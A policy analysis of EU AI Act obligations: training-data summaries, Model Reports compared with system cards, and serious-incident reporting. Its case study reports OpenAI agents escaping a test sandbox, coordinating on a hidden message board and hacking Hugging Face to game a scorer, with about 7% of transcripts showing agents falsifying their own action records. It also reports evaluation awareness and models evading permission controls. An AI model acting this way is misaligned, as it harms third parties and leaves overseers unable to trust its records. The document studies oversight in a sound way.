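| Anthropic | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 |
| IBM | 0 | 4 |
| WRITER | 0 | 2 |
| ServiceNow | 0 | 1 |

Signing the Transparency chapter seems to be a poor guide to whether a company publishes its summaries. Meta and xAI did not sign it but have no apparent gaps, while the lab could not find a summary from three companies that signed the whole Code.

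The right-hand column is less certain than the left. The lab calls its analysis preliminary, and one summary can cover several models if its content applies to all of them. Google uses one summary for a whole family of models, so its total of two understates how many models it has covered. The six Anthropic models without a summary are all versions of Claude 4, and some may share a pre-training run with models from before August 2025. The lab does not list GPT-5 in either group.

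The AI Accountability Lab may also have missed some summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes finding some almost by accident. OpenAI had put its summaries on the general help page about the AI Act, apart from its model documentation. It had also published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently none for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. That could be legitimate if Luna is the base model for Sol, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

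In August the lab mainly criticized the content of the summaries. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl did not identify the version, so nobody could look up which pages were in it. Some companies wrote that they "may" take a measure, which leaves unclear whether they did. The largest developers' grades have stayed low. In December most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries had a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the French start-up Pleias had an A+ for both. The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, but anyone can check that the summaries omit the domain names.

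Open Future doubts that trade secrets explain the omission. It suspects that all the large developers train on nearly the same public material, so their lists of domains would look almost identical, and that they would prefer not to admit this. Legal risk is another plausible reason, because a list of domains would help copyright holders decide whom to sue. Reddit has already sued Anthropic over alleged scraping of its users' comments.

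The AI Office could ask for the domain names, since it can request information that is not on the Model Documentation Form. In late August, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported this and the copyright requests, which went to more than 30 companies, and noted that many developers had so far provided only thin summaries or none. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following week with its summary on time, but the summary still had no domain names.

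## The Safety and Security Model Report, compared with a public system card

Dangerous capabilities belong in the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report, not in the Model Documentation Form. In a Model Report, the company applies its Framework to a particular model and explains why it released the model.

The table gives the main rules for both documents, from the Safety and Security chapter that the European Commission published in July 2025.

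| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | The company approves it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | The AI Office has access by the time the model goes on the market |
| Delivery after approval | Within five business days | Within five business days for updates |
| Permitted delay | None | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report |
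| Regular review | At least every 12 months | Every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Permitted redactions | None | Only those that national security law requires |

### What the Framework contains

The core of a Framework is a set of risk tiers. For each kind of harm, the company defines measurable levels of capability and lists the safeguards a model would need at each level. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so the company has to decide in advance what a more dangerous model would look like. It must also explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable. The Code does not set the tiers, so two signatories can define them differently.

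The company also forecasts when one of its models will first exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state the assumptions behind it. The Framework also covers who is responsible for which risks, when the company runs quick tests during development, and whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to release a model. If an American company had given the US government a say in its releases, it would have to disclose that in the Framework.

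Companies must review the Framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works, for instance after a serious incident or a near miss. In the review, a company records any cases in which it did not follow its own Framework, and why. Officials would probably be more interested in that record than in the Framework, but they would have to ask for it, because the company only has to send them the Framework, its updates and a log of what changed.

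Some companies publish their Frameworks. Anthropic has published its Frontier Compliance Framework, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 presents it as the company's way of complying with the Code and California's transparency law. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has the same versions or longer ones.

### When the Model Report is due

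A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, either through a secure channel or a public link. The company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and it doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model. Officials may first see its reasoning on the day the model is released.

The AI Office may also have to wait longer for most of the report. A signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape. The interim report does not have to include the test results or the descriptions of safeguards and security. Europeans could therefore be using a model for up to three weeks before the AI Office receives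 the evidence behind the company's argument that it is safe.

Signatories may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it, not to protect trade secrets. For an American company, these would mainly be American laws. Tests of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon are the most likely to be redacted, because they can involve classified information. Companies may not redact details that a government would merely prefer to keep from the AI Office. The Code does not tell companies to describe what they have removed, so officials may find it hard to check whether a redaction was necessary.

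A company must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for releasing the model no longer holds. This could happen because the model has gained new tools, people are using it differently, or a similar model has been involved in a serious incident. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before it releases the change. Otherwise it must finish within "a reasonable amount of time".

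The six-month updates apply only to a company's most capable models. A company can skip one if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. Anthropic may seldom have to make these updates. It released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, so Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each had a successor well within six months.

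### What the Model Report must contain

A Model Report starts by describing the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it, and how it differs from the company's other models. This description can be high-level. The company keeps a detailed account of the architecture and hands it over only if the AI Office asks for it. The report must also cover how people use the model and how the company expects them to use it, including any use in developing, supervising or testing other AI models.

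The company then specifies how it intends the model to behave by setting out the principles the model should follow, which of them take priority, and the topics on which the model should refuse to help. It also provides the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user writes anything. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that the Code formalises an existing practice here, since OpenAI already publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for Claude.

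The most important part is probably the justification for release. The company must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin it has allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions its argument would fail. Officials can then hold the company to those conditions. For example, if the company had written that its argument depended on a certain safeguard, and someone broke that safeguard, it would have to reconsider the argument and update the report. The company also describes how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

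Every Model Report must address four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
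- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company also has to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health, fundamental rights or democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, it develops scenarios of how the harm could happen and estimates the probability and severity. It compares the risk when its safeguards are in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. The estimates don't have to be numerical, and a company may rate a risk "moderate". A Model Report could therefore follow the Code and still leave officials unsure how serious the company thinks a risk is.

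The rules on evidence are stricter. The company must report all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and describe the tasks and scoring methods. It must also explain how testers got the model to perform at its best and, where possible, report how people score on the same tasks. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, plus the records of any individual test runs that changed its view of a risk.

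Random samples matter because a company that picks its own examples can pick flattering ones. But five samples can easily miss rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in one test run out of a hundred, five random runs have only about a 5% chance of including a case, and officials would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance. The Code lets them ask for a "sufficiently large number" of samples, so how much they learn depends partly on whether they ask and have time to read what they get.

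The company must describe all its safeguards against misuse and their limitations. It must also explain which attackers it intends to keep out and how. These must at least include insiders and a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The Code counts AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems as insiders. If the company departs from the Code's list of security measures, it must show that its alternatives achieve the same result.

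The Model Report should also include independent evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The company describes the access and resources it gave the evaluators, or has them send that information directly to the AI Office. This helps officials judge a reassuring result, because evaluators who get only two days with a restricted version of a model may miss problems. If no outside evaluator took part, the company has to justify this.

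Finally, the company outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and reports any discoveries that change the risks from AI more widely. Such discoveries are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and could include a new way of making models more capable, an architecture that needs much less computation, or a change that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

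### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic has signed the whole Code, so Anthropic Ireland, the official provider of its models in Europe, must give the AI Office a Model Report.

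If Fable 5.2 shares a pre-training run with an earlier model, Anthropic may owe an updated report rather than a new one. This would make little difference to the timing. A new report would have been due by 9 November, whereas Anthropic would have had to finish an update before the release and deliver it within five business days of approving it.

The Model Report on Fable 5.2 is not public, so the table below compares what the Code requires with what Anthropic has published. The last column shows what the report should add if Anthropic follows the Code. The public material consists of the system cards for Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 and the redacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) went through the Fable 5.2 card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The Risk Report predates Fable 5.2, but Anthropic uses its system cards to update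 the assessment.

| Required in the Model Report | What Anthropic has published | What only the AI Office would get |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training | General types of data and stages of training | An outline of the architecture and how it differs from earlier models |
| Versions and uses | How Fable and Mythos differ; some findings from internal use | A fuller account of use, including in building and supervising other models |
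| Intended behaviour | Claude's constitution and usage policy | Any system prompts Anthropic has not published |
| Reasons for release | Judgements on the main risk thresholds, with some of the reasoning | The full case, with safety margins and the conditions under which it would fail |
| Risk analysis | Sections on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, misalignment and influence campaigns | Scenarios and estimates for every identified risk, with and without safeguards |
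| Test results | Scores and methods for many tests | All relevant results, with random samples from each test |
| Safeguards | Filters that block dangerous requests, and tests of how well they hold | Every safeguard and its limits, including details that could help attackers |
| Security | Sections on protecting the model's parameters and isolating it during tests | The attackers Anthropic prepares for and all its defences |
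| Outside evaluation | Sections on testing by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute | Fuller reports, where confidentiality allows, and the access evaluators had |
| Next six months | Notes on unreleased models in the Risk Report | Planned techniques, expected capabilities and new safeguards |
| Changes in the wider risk landscape | Measures of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Any discoveries Anthropic keeps from competitors |

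The public system card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and some of it is unflattering. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that the model had worked around safety filters or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases, and that during an outside partner's tests the model had exploited a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach.

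The same card covers harmful manipulation, the Code's fourth risk. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the "Tier 2" range on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Signatories have to set measurable tiers for this risk, so the Code may well be why Anthropic published the result.

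The columns differ most on architecture, security and future plans. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Fable 5, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz found no meaningful changes in the training section of the Fable 5.2 card. The Model Report should supply some of the missing information, although an outline of the architecture may be too general to tell experts much.

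On the risks themselves, the AI Office would mainly get a better chance to check Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for example. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had crossed the first threshold but not the second, and that Fable 5.2 had not crossed the second either.

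The Fable 5.2 card describes an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 to work on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the virus scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But none of the resulting reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

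Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on the second threshold but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered it. The Code addresses this complaint by requiring that tiers be measurable and that the Model Report give the safety margin and the conditions that would overturn the company's conclusion. If Anthropic's report gives the number, the AI Office knows how close Fable 5.2 came to the threshold, though the public does not. If the report is as vague on this as Mowshowitz found the card, officials have grounds to ask for a better answer.

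Mowshowitz also disagreed with Anthropic about another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. He thought Fable 5.2 should have triggered it, but Anthropic did not treat it as triggered in the card. Days before the release, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. A Model Report must cover how a company uses its model to develop other models, so the AI Office should have more evidence on this than Mowshowitz does.

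The Model Report would probably have some of the same gaps as the public card. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) examined how often the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic found strong signs that this recognition had shaped the model's choices in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. This is a problem for a safety assessment because the model may behave worse outside tests. cheema found the results incomplete and confusingly worded, and criticised Anthropic for saying little about how the recognition changed the model's behaviour.

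The AI Office should get all the relevant results and an explanation of the scoring, which would clear up any confusion about the 43%. But if Anthropic never measured the effect on behaviour, it can't report that effect. Random samples would not settle the question either, because the score depends partly on readings of the model's internal activity, and the samples only need to show inputs and outputs.

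The Model Report could also be much closer to the system card than it looks in the table. A company can refer to reports it has already given the AI Office, and some required items can be links to public pages. Anthropic has little reason to write a second account of tests it has already described in public. Its report will most likely overlap heavily with the card and add the sections that Anthropic would not publish.

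### OpenAI and the missing risk tiers

OpenAI described its approach to the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before the AI Office could start enforcing the Act. Like the company's 2025 announcement that it would sign the Code, the document points mostly to practices that predate it, including outside experts' tests of OpenAI's models and the public Model Spec. The newer Frontier Governance Framework builds on the Preparedness Framework, in place since 2023, and explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements, including the Code. OpenAI says the two frameworks cover "model reporting", among other matters, but does not say that it has sent the AI Office a Model Report.

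The Frontier Governance Framework follows the Code closely. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model for the Code's four risks and assigning the model a tier from one to three for each risk. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had not done this in public for any major model since. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention the tiers or have sections for the four risks.

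The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law at least three times in 2026. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an earlier claim by the group that OpenAI had failed to keep its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk.

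OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The reply is partly persuasive for cyber offence, where a tier from one to three would add little to what OpenAI has already made public. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

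OpenAI's reply is weaker on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk, so OpenAI cannot use its Preparedness results as a substitute. As Forlini noted, the omission is striking because AI agents had recently escaped their developers' control. OpenAI's statement about its frameworks also does not explain why the company promised tiers in May and left them out of the system cards that followed.

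A tier missing from a system card may still appear in the Model Report. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a full assessment of Astra for all four risks, in which case the AI Office knows something important about the model that the public doesn't. If OpenAI did not, it has broken a central commitment of the Code, which requires signatories to set measurable tiers for each of the four risks and use them to decide whether a model is safe enough. The Midas Project's evidence fits both possibilities, and only OpenAI and the AI Office can tell which is true.

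### Public summaries and California's law

The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A summary of a Model Report must describe in general terms the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The company may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards or security.

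A company need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Anthropic would struggle to show this for Fable 5.2, which it advertised as an improvement in coding, reasoning and vision. For a new flagship model, it is harder to tell when publication is "necessary", because the Code does not define the word and the company makes the first decision.

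If OpenAI relies on its system cards as the public summaries, the lack of a loss-of-control assessment would be a problem under the Code as well, since a summary of a company's assessment of four risks should presumably cover all four. But OpenAI could argue that publishing that part was unnecessary, or that it was too sensitive to publish.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) leaves less room for such arguments because it makes publication a legal duty. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as much narrower than an earlier one that the governor had vetoed.

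California's law covers much of the same ground as the Code's two documents, which is why Anthropic can use a single framework for both the law and the Code. A European who wants to know how Anthropic or OpenAI decides whether a model is too dangerous can read the document that California requires the company to publish. The Code's requirement to send the Framework to Brussels therefore adds less than it would have in 2025, when no such law was in force.

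The overlap is smaller for Model Reports. California's law requires only summaries, which companies may redact to protect trade secrets or security. It does not require companies to publish random samples from each test, a full account of their defences against theft, or plans for the next six months. Its definition of catastrophic risk also does not mention mass manipulation. In these areas, a Model Report should give the AI Office information that companies have no duty to publish in the EU or the US.

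### Deliveries and quality

Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed system cards before the Code existed, so such a card is not evidence that a company has sent the AI Office a Model Report. The Commission's account of the first year also leaves this unclear, because it names no documents.

Companies have a practical reason to submit Model Reports, because skipping one makes compliance harder for later models. The Code reduces some duties for a new model that is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model", for instance by removing the need for a public summary. A model put on the market after the Code came out can serve as the reference only if the AI Office has received its Model Report.

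The criticisms by Mowshowitz, cheema and the Midas Project concern public documents, so they are at best indirect evidence of how good the confidential reports are. The AI Office is in a better position to judge, and it has found some of the documents companies sent it insufficient.

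## OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach

A Model Report covers the harm a model might do, but if a systemic-risk model is involved in actual harm, its provider may owe the AI Office a serious incident report. The best-documented case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's report to the AI Office about the breach is confidential, but enough is public about it for outsiders to estimate what the report could have added.

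### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised the Act for leaving many of these terms vague or undefined. The list does not include hacking, so a company whose model broke into someone else's servers could argue that nobody was hurt and that the damage to property was not serious.

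Signatories of the Code have less room to make that argument. Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter requires them to track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life, and the Code sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved in the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines.

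| Type of incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It may cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

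### The Commission's template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The stated aim, which appears in MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), was to make reporting consistent and transparent. The initial report covers seven items:

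1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. a description of the available evidence of the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response
7. what the company recommends that the authorities do

The company may leave two more items for later reports. One is a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The other is any related pattern the company found while monitoring the model, such as a series of near misses.

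The company reports what it knows at the time and records what information is missing. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but thinks the principle may not hold in practice.

Officials should therefore learn within days which model was involved and who was harmed, but they may wait much longer to learn why the incident happened or whether the company missed earlier warnings.

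### The breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, the company ran the models without some of their usual safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models worked as agents, each pursuing a task over many steps without a person directing it. Some agents found ways to reach the internet and message one another, and went on to attack Hugging Face.

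No person told the agents to do this. Many of them were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, and they looked for ways to cheat. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials, including passwords, and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

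The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers Hugging Face's disclosure, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covers OpenAI's.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use an improvised message board, and sees agents reach the internet without permission |
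| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected internal system offline; testing resumes two days later |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, without knowing whose model was behind it |
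| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 31 July | Commission officials say that OpenAI has informed them |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account |

### Whether Brussels knew first

Commission officials said they had heard from OpenAI before the public did. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes one of them saying the Commission had "been informed by the two providers of incidents bilaterally before they become public". The other provider was Anthropic, which had just disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests.

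If this is accurate, the Commission can hardly have learned of OpenAI's role much more than a day before the public did, because OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. The breach itself had been public since 16 July. The Commission would have had more notice if OpenAI had told it about the warnings in May, June or early July, but there is no public sign that OpenAI did.

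It is also unclear when OpenAI sent a formal report, because no date has been made public. The officials said only that they had been informed and expected more information. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirmed that the company had reported the breach to the AI Office, though it had not reported every incident.

If the clock started on 20 July and OpenAI treated the event as a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report was due by 25 July and an update in the second half of August. The Code counts the deadline for the final report from the day the incident is resolved. That deadline fell in September if OpenAI considered the incident resolved once it had contained the agents, or in late October or later if it waited until it had finished its investigation. It is not known whether OpenAI met any of these deadlines. The AI Office could not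 yet have fined it for a late report in July.

Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) says it probably falls outside the rules because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, which weakens the exemption argument at least for that model.

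### What the public found out

For more than a month the public had only a partial account from OpenAI. In late July, Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's disclosure with Hugging Face's. At about the same time, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed what outsiders still needed to know: how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that had taken, whether the test environment was secure enough, and whether similar events should have warned the company.

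An initial report to the AI Office could have answered some of these questions. But earlier warnings and failed safeguards fall mostly under the two items that the Code lets companies report later, so even if OpenAI followed the Code in July, officials could still have had many of the same unanswered questions as everyone else.

OpenAI filled most of those gaps on 26 August with a long post and a technical report. METR, which later estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published a separate investigation the same day. The table compares the template's items with these public accounts, and its last column is an estimate.

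| Item in the template | What OpenAI and METR published | What the confidential report could add |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | A detailed timeline from May to July | Little |
| Harm and victims | The systems and kinds of data affected at Hugging Face | More about other companies affected, and any effects in the EU |
| Chain of events | Long accounts of what the agents did | Details withheld for security or commercial reasons |
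| Model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model of comparable scale | The research model's identity and its relation to OpenAI's products |
| Available evidence | Excerpts from agents' messages and reasoning | A description of everything OpenAI has kept |
| Response | New safeguards, a pause in some training, new rules for handling alerts | Deadlines, and technical details of the repairs |
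| Recommendations to the authorities | General lessons for AI developers | What OpenAI wants the AI Office to do |
| Root cause | Misbehaviour that training had reinforced, impossible tasks, missing safeguards | Results of OpenAI's continuing review of its own response |
| Patterns and near misses | Earlier events in May and June, and signs of rising misbehaviour during training | Near misses that OpenAI has not disclosed |

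In its public account, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not applied the safeguards on its commercial products to all its internal tests, and that its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover the tests in question. It said that its current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI also said it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

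### METR's investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the public its best outside account of the breach. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

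They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI had already corrected that belief in early August at the Black Hat security conference, where it described a collective of agents.

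METR also concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test, as early accounts had suggested. Many agents could already produce the answers but believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check how they had got them. A regulator could learn from this that keeping the answers secret would not have removed the agents' main reason for cheating.

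The agents had looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but it still affects how far anyone can trust an incident report based on such records. Officials who receive only a description of the evidence cannot check the records.

The investigation had limits, many of which OpenAI set. It covered events from 26 June to 13 July, though in practice mostly the last week. It left out the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the breach and its planned repairs. METR therefore did not check OpenAI's explanation of the missed warnings or its claim about improved monitoring. OpenAI did engage the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings.

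METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its findings.

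### What a confidential report could still add

Before 26 August, the AI Office may have known much more than the public. OpenAI could have told officials in July about the missed warnings, the number of agents and the role of the research model. But OpenAI's own understanding was still changing, so an accurate initial report might have been fairly short. METR had to go back to the company twice as questions and gaps in the data emerged.

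After 26 August, the advantage would have been smaller. The most useful addition would probably be a fuller account of how OpenAI handled the warnings. OpenAI has said publicly that an internal team noticed misbehaviour in late May and that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance in early July. It has not fully explained why the information did not reach them, and was still reviewing the matter when it published its report. A thorough root cause analysis for the AI Office should cover this, since a company that fixes its software but not the way it handles warnings could miss later warnings too.

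The confidential report might also contain less evidence than METR saw. The template requires only a description of the available material, so OpenAI would not have to attach the transcripts. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of agents' raw reasoning, while OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The AI Office could ask for the private report, but there is no public indication that the office has seen it.

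### How the Commission responded

Officials were cautious at first. On 31 July they said that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide more information and that the Commission would consider whether to follow up "more formally". One said the incidents showed why developers needed to monitor their models. Neither publicly assessed the quality of what OpenAI had sent.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was more pointed in September, when he discussed OpenAI's report on another incident. He said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The same standard would presumably apply to the report on Hugging Face.

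The AI Office had by then sent OpenAI formal questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reports that the Office did so after judging that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. It is unclear whether this criticism covers OpenAI's incident report, which would not be voluntary if the Act required it. If Euronews meant the first formal requests, of 24 August, officials reached their judgement at least two days before OpenAI published its full account. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

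### No duty to let outsiders investigate

OpenAI chose to invite METR. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation of any incident, however serious. They also do not require companies to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. Under the Code, the company whose model caused the harm writes the root cause analysis.

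The AI Office can investigate for itself, and the Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But officials have to decide to use these powers, and they start from the company's account. If that account leaves out an early warning, they may not know to ask about it.

GovAI recommends making independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and extending reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use. An investigator with a legal mandate would not need a company's invitation or have to accept its choice of dates. But METR praised OpenAI for answering questions freely and sharing extra data, and a company under compulsory investigation might have its lawyers answer instead. To address this, GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would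 give companies some protection if they report early and candidly.

### California's decision

GovAI notes that California officials concluded the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI is based in California, but the EU received an incident report.

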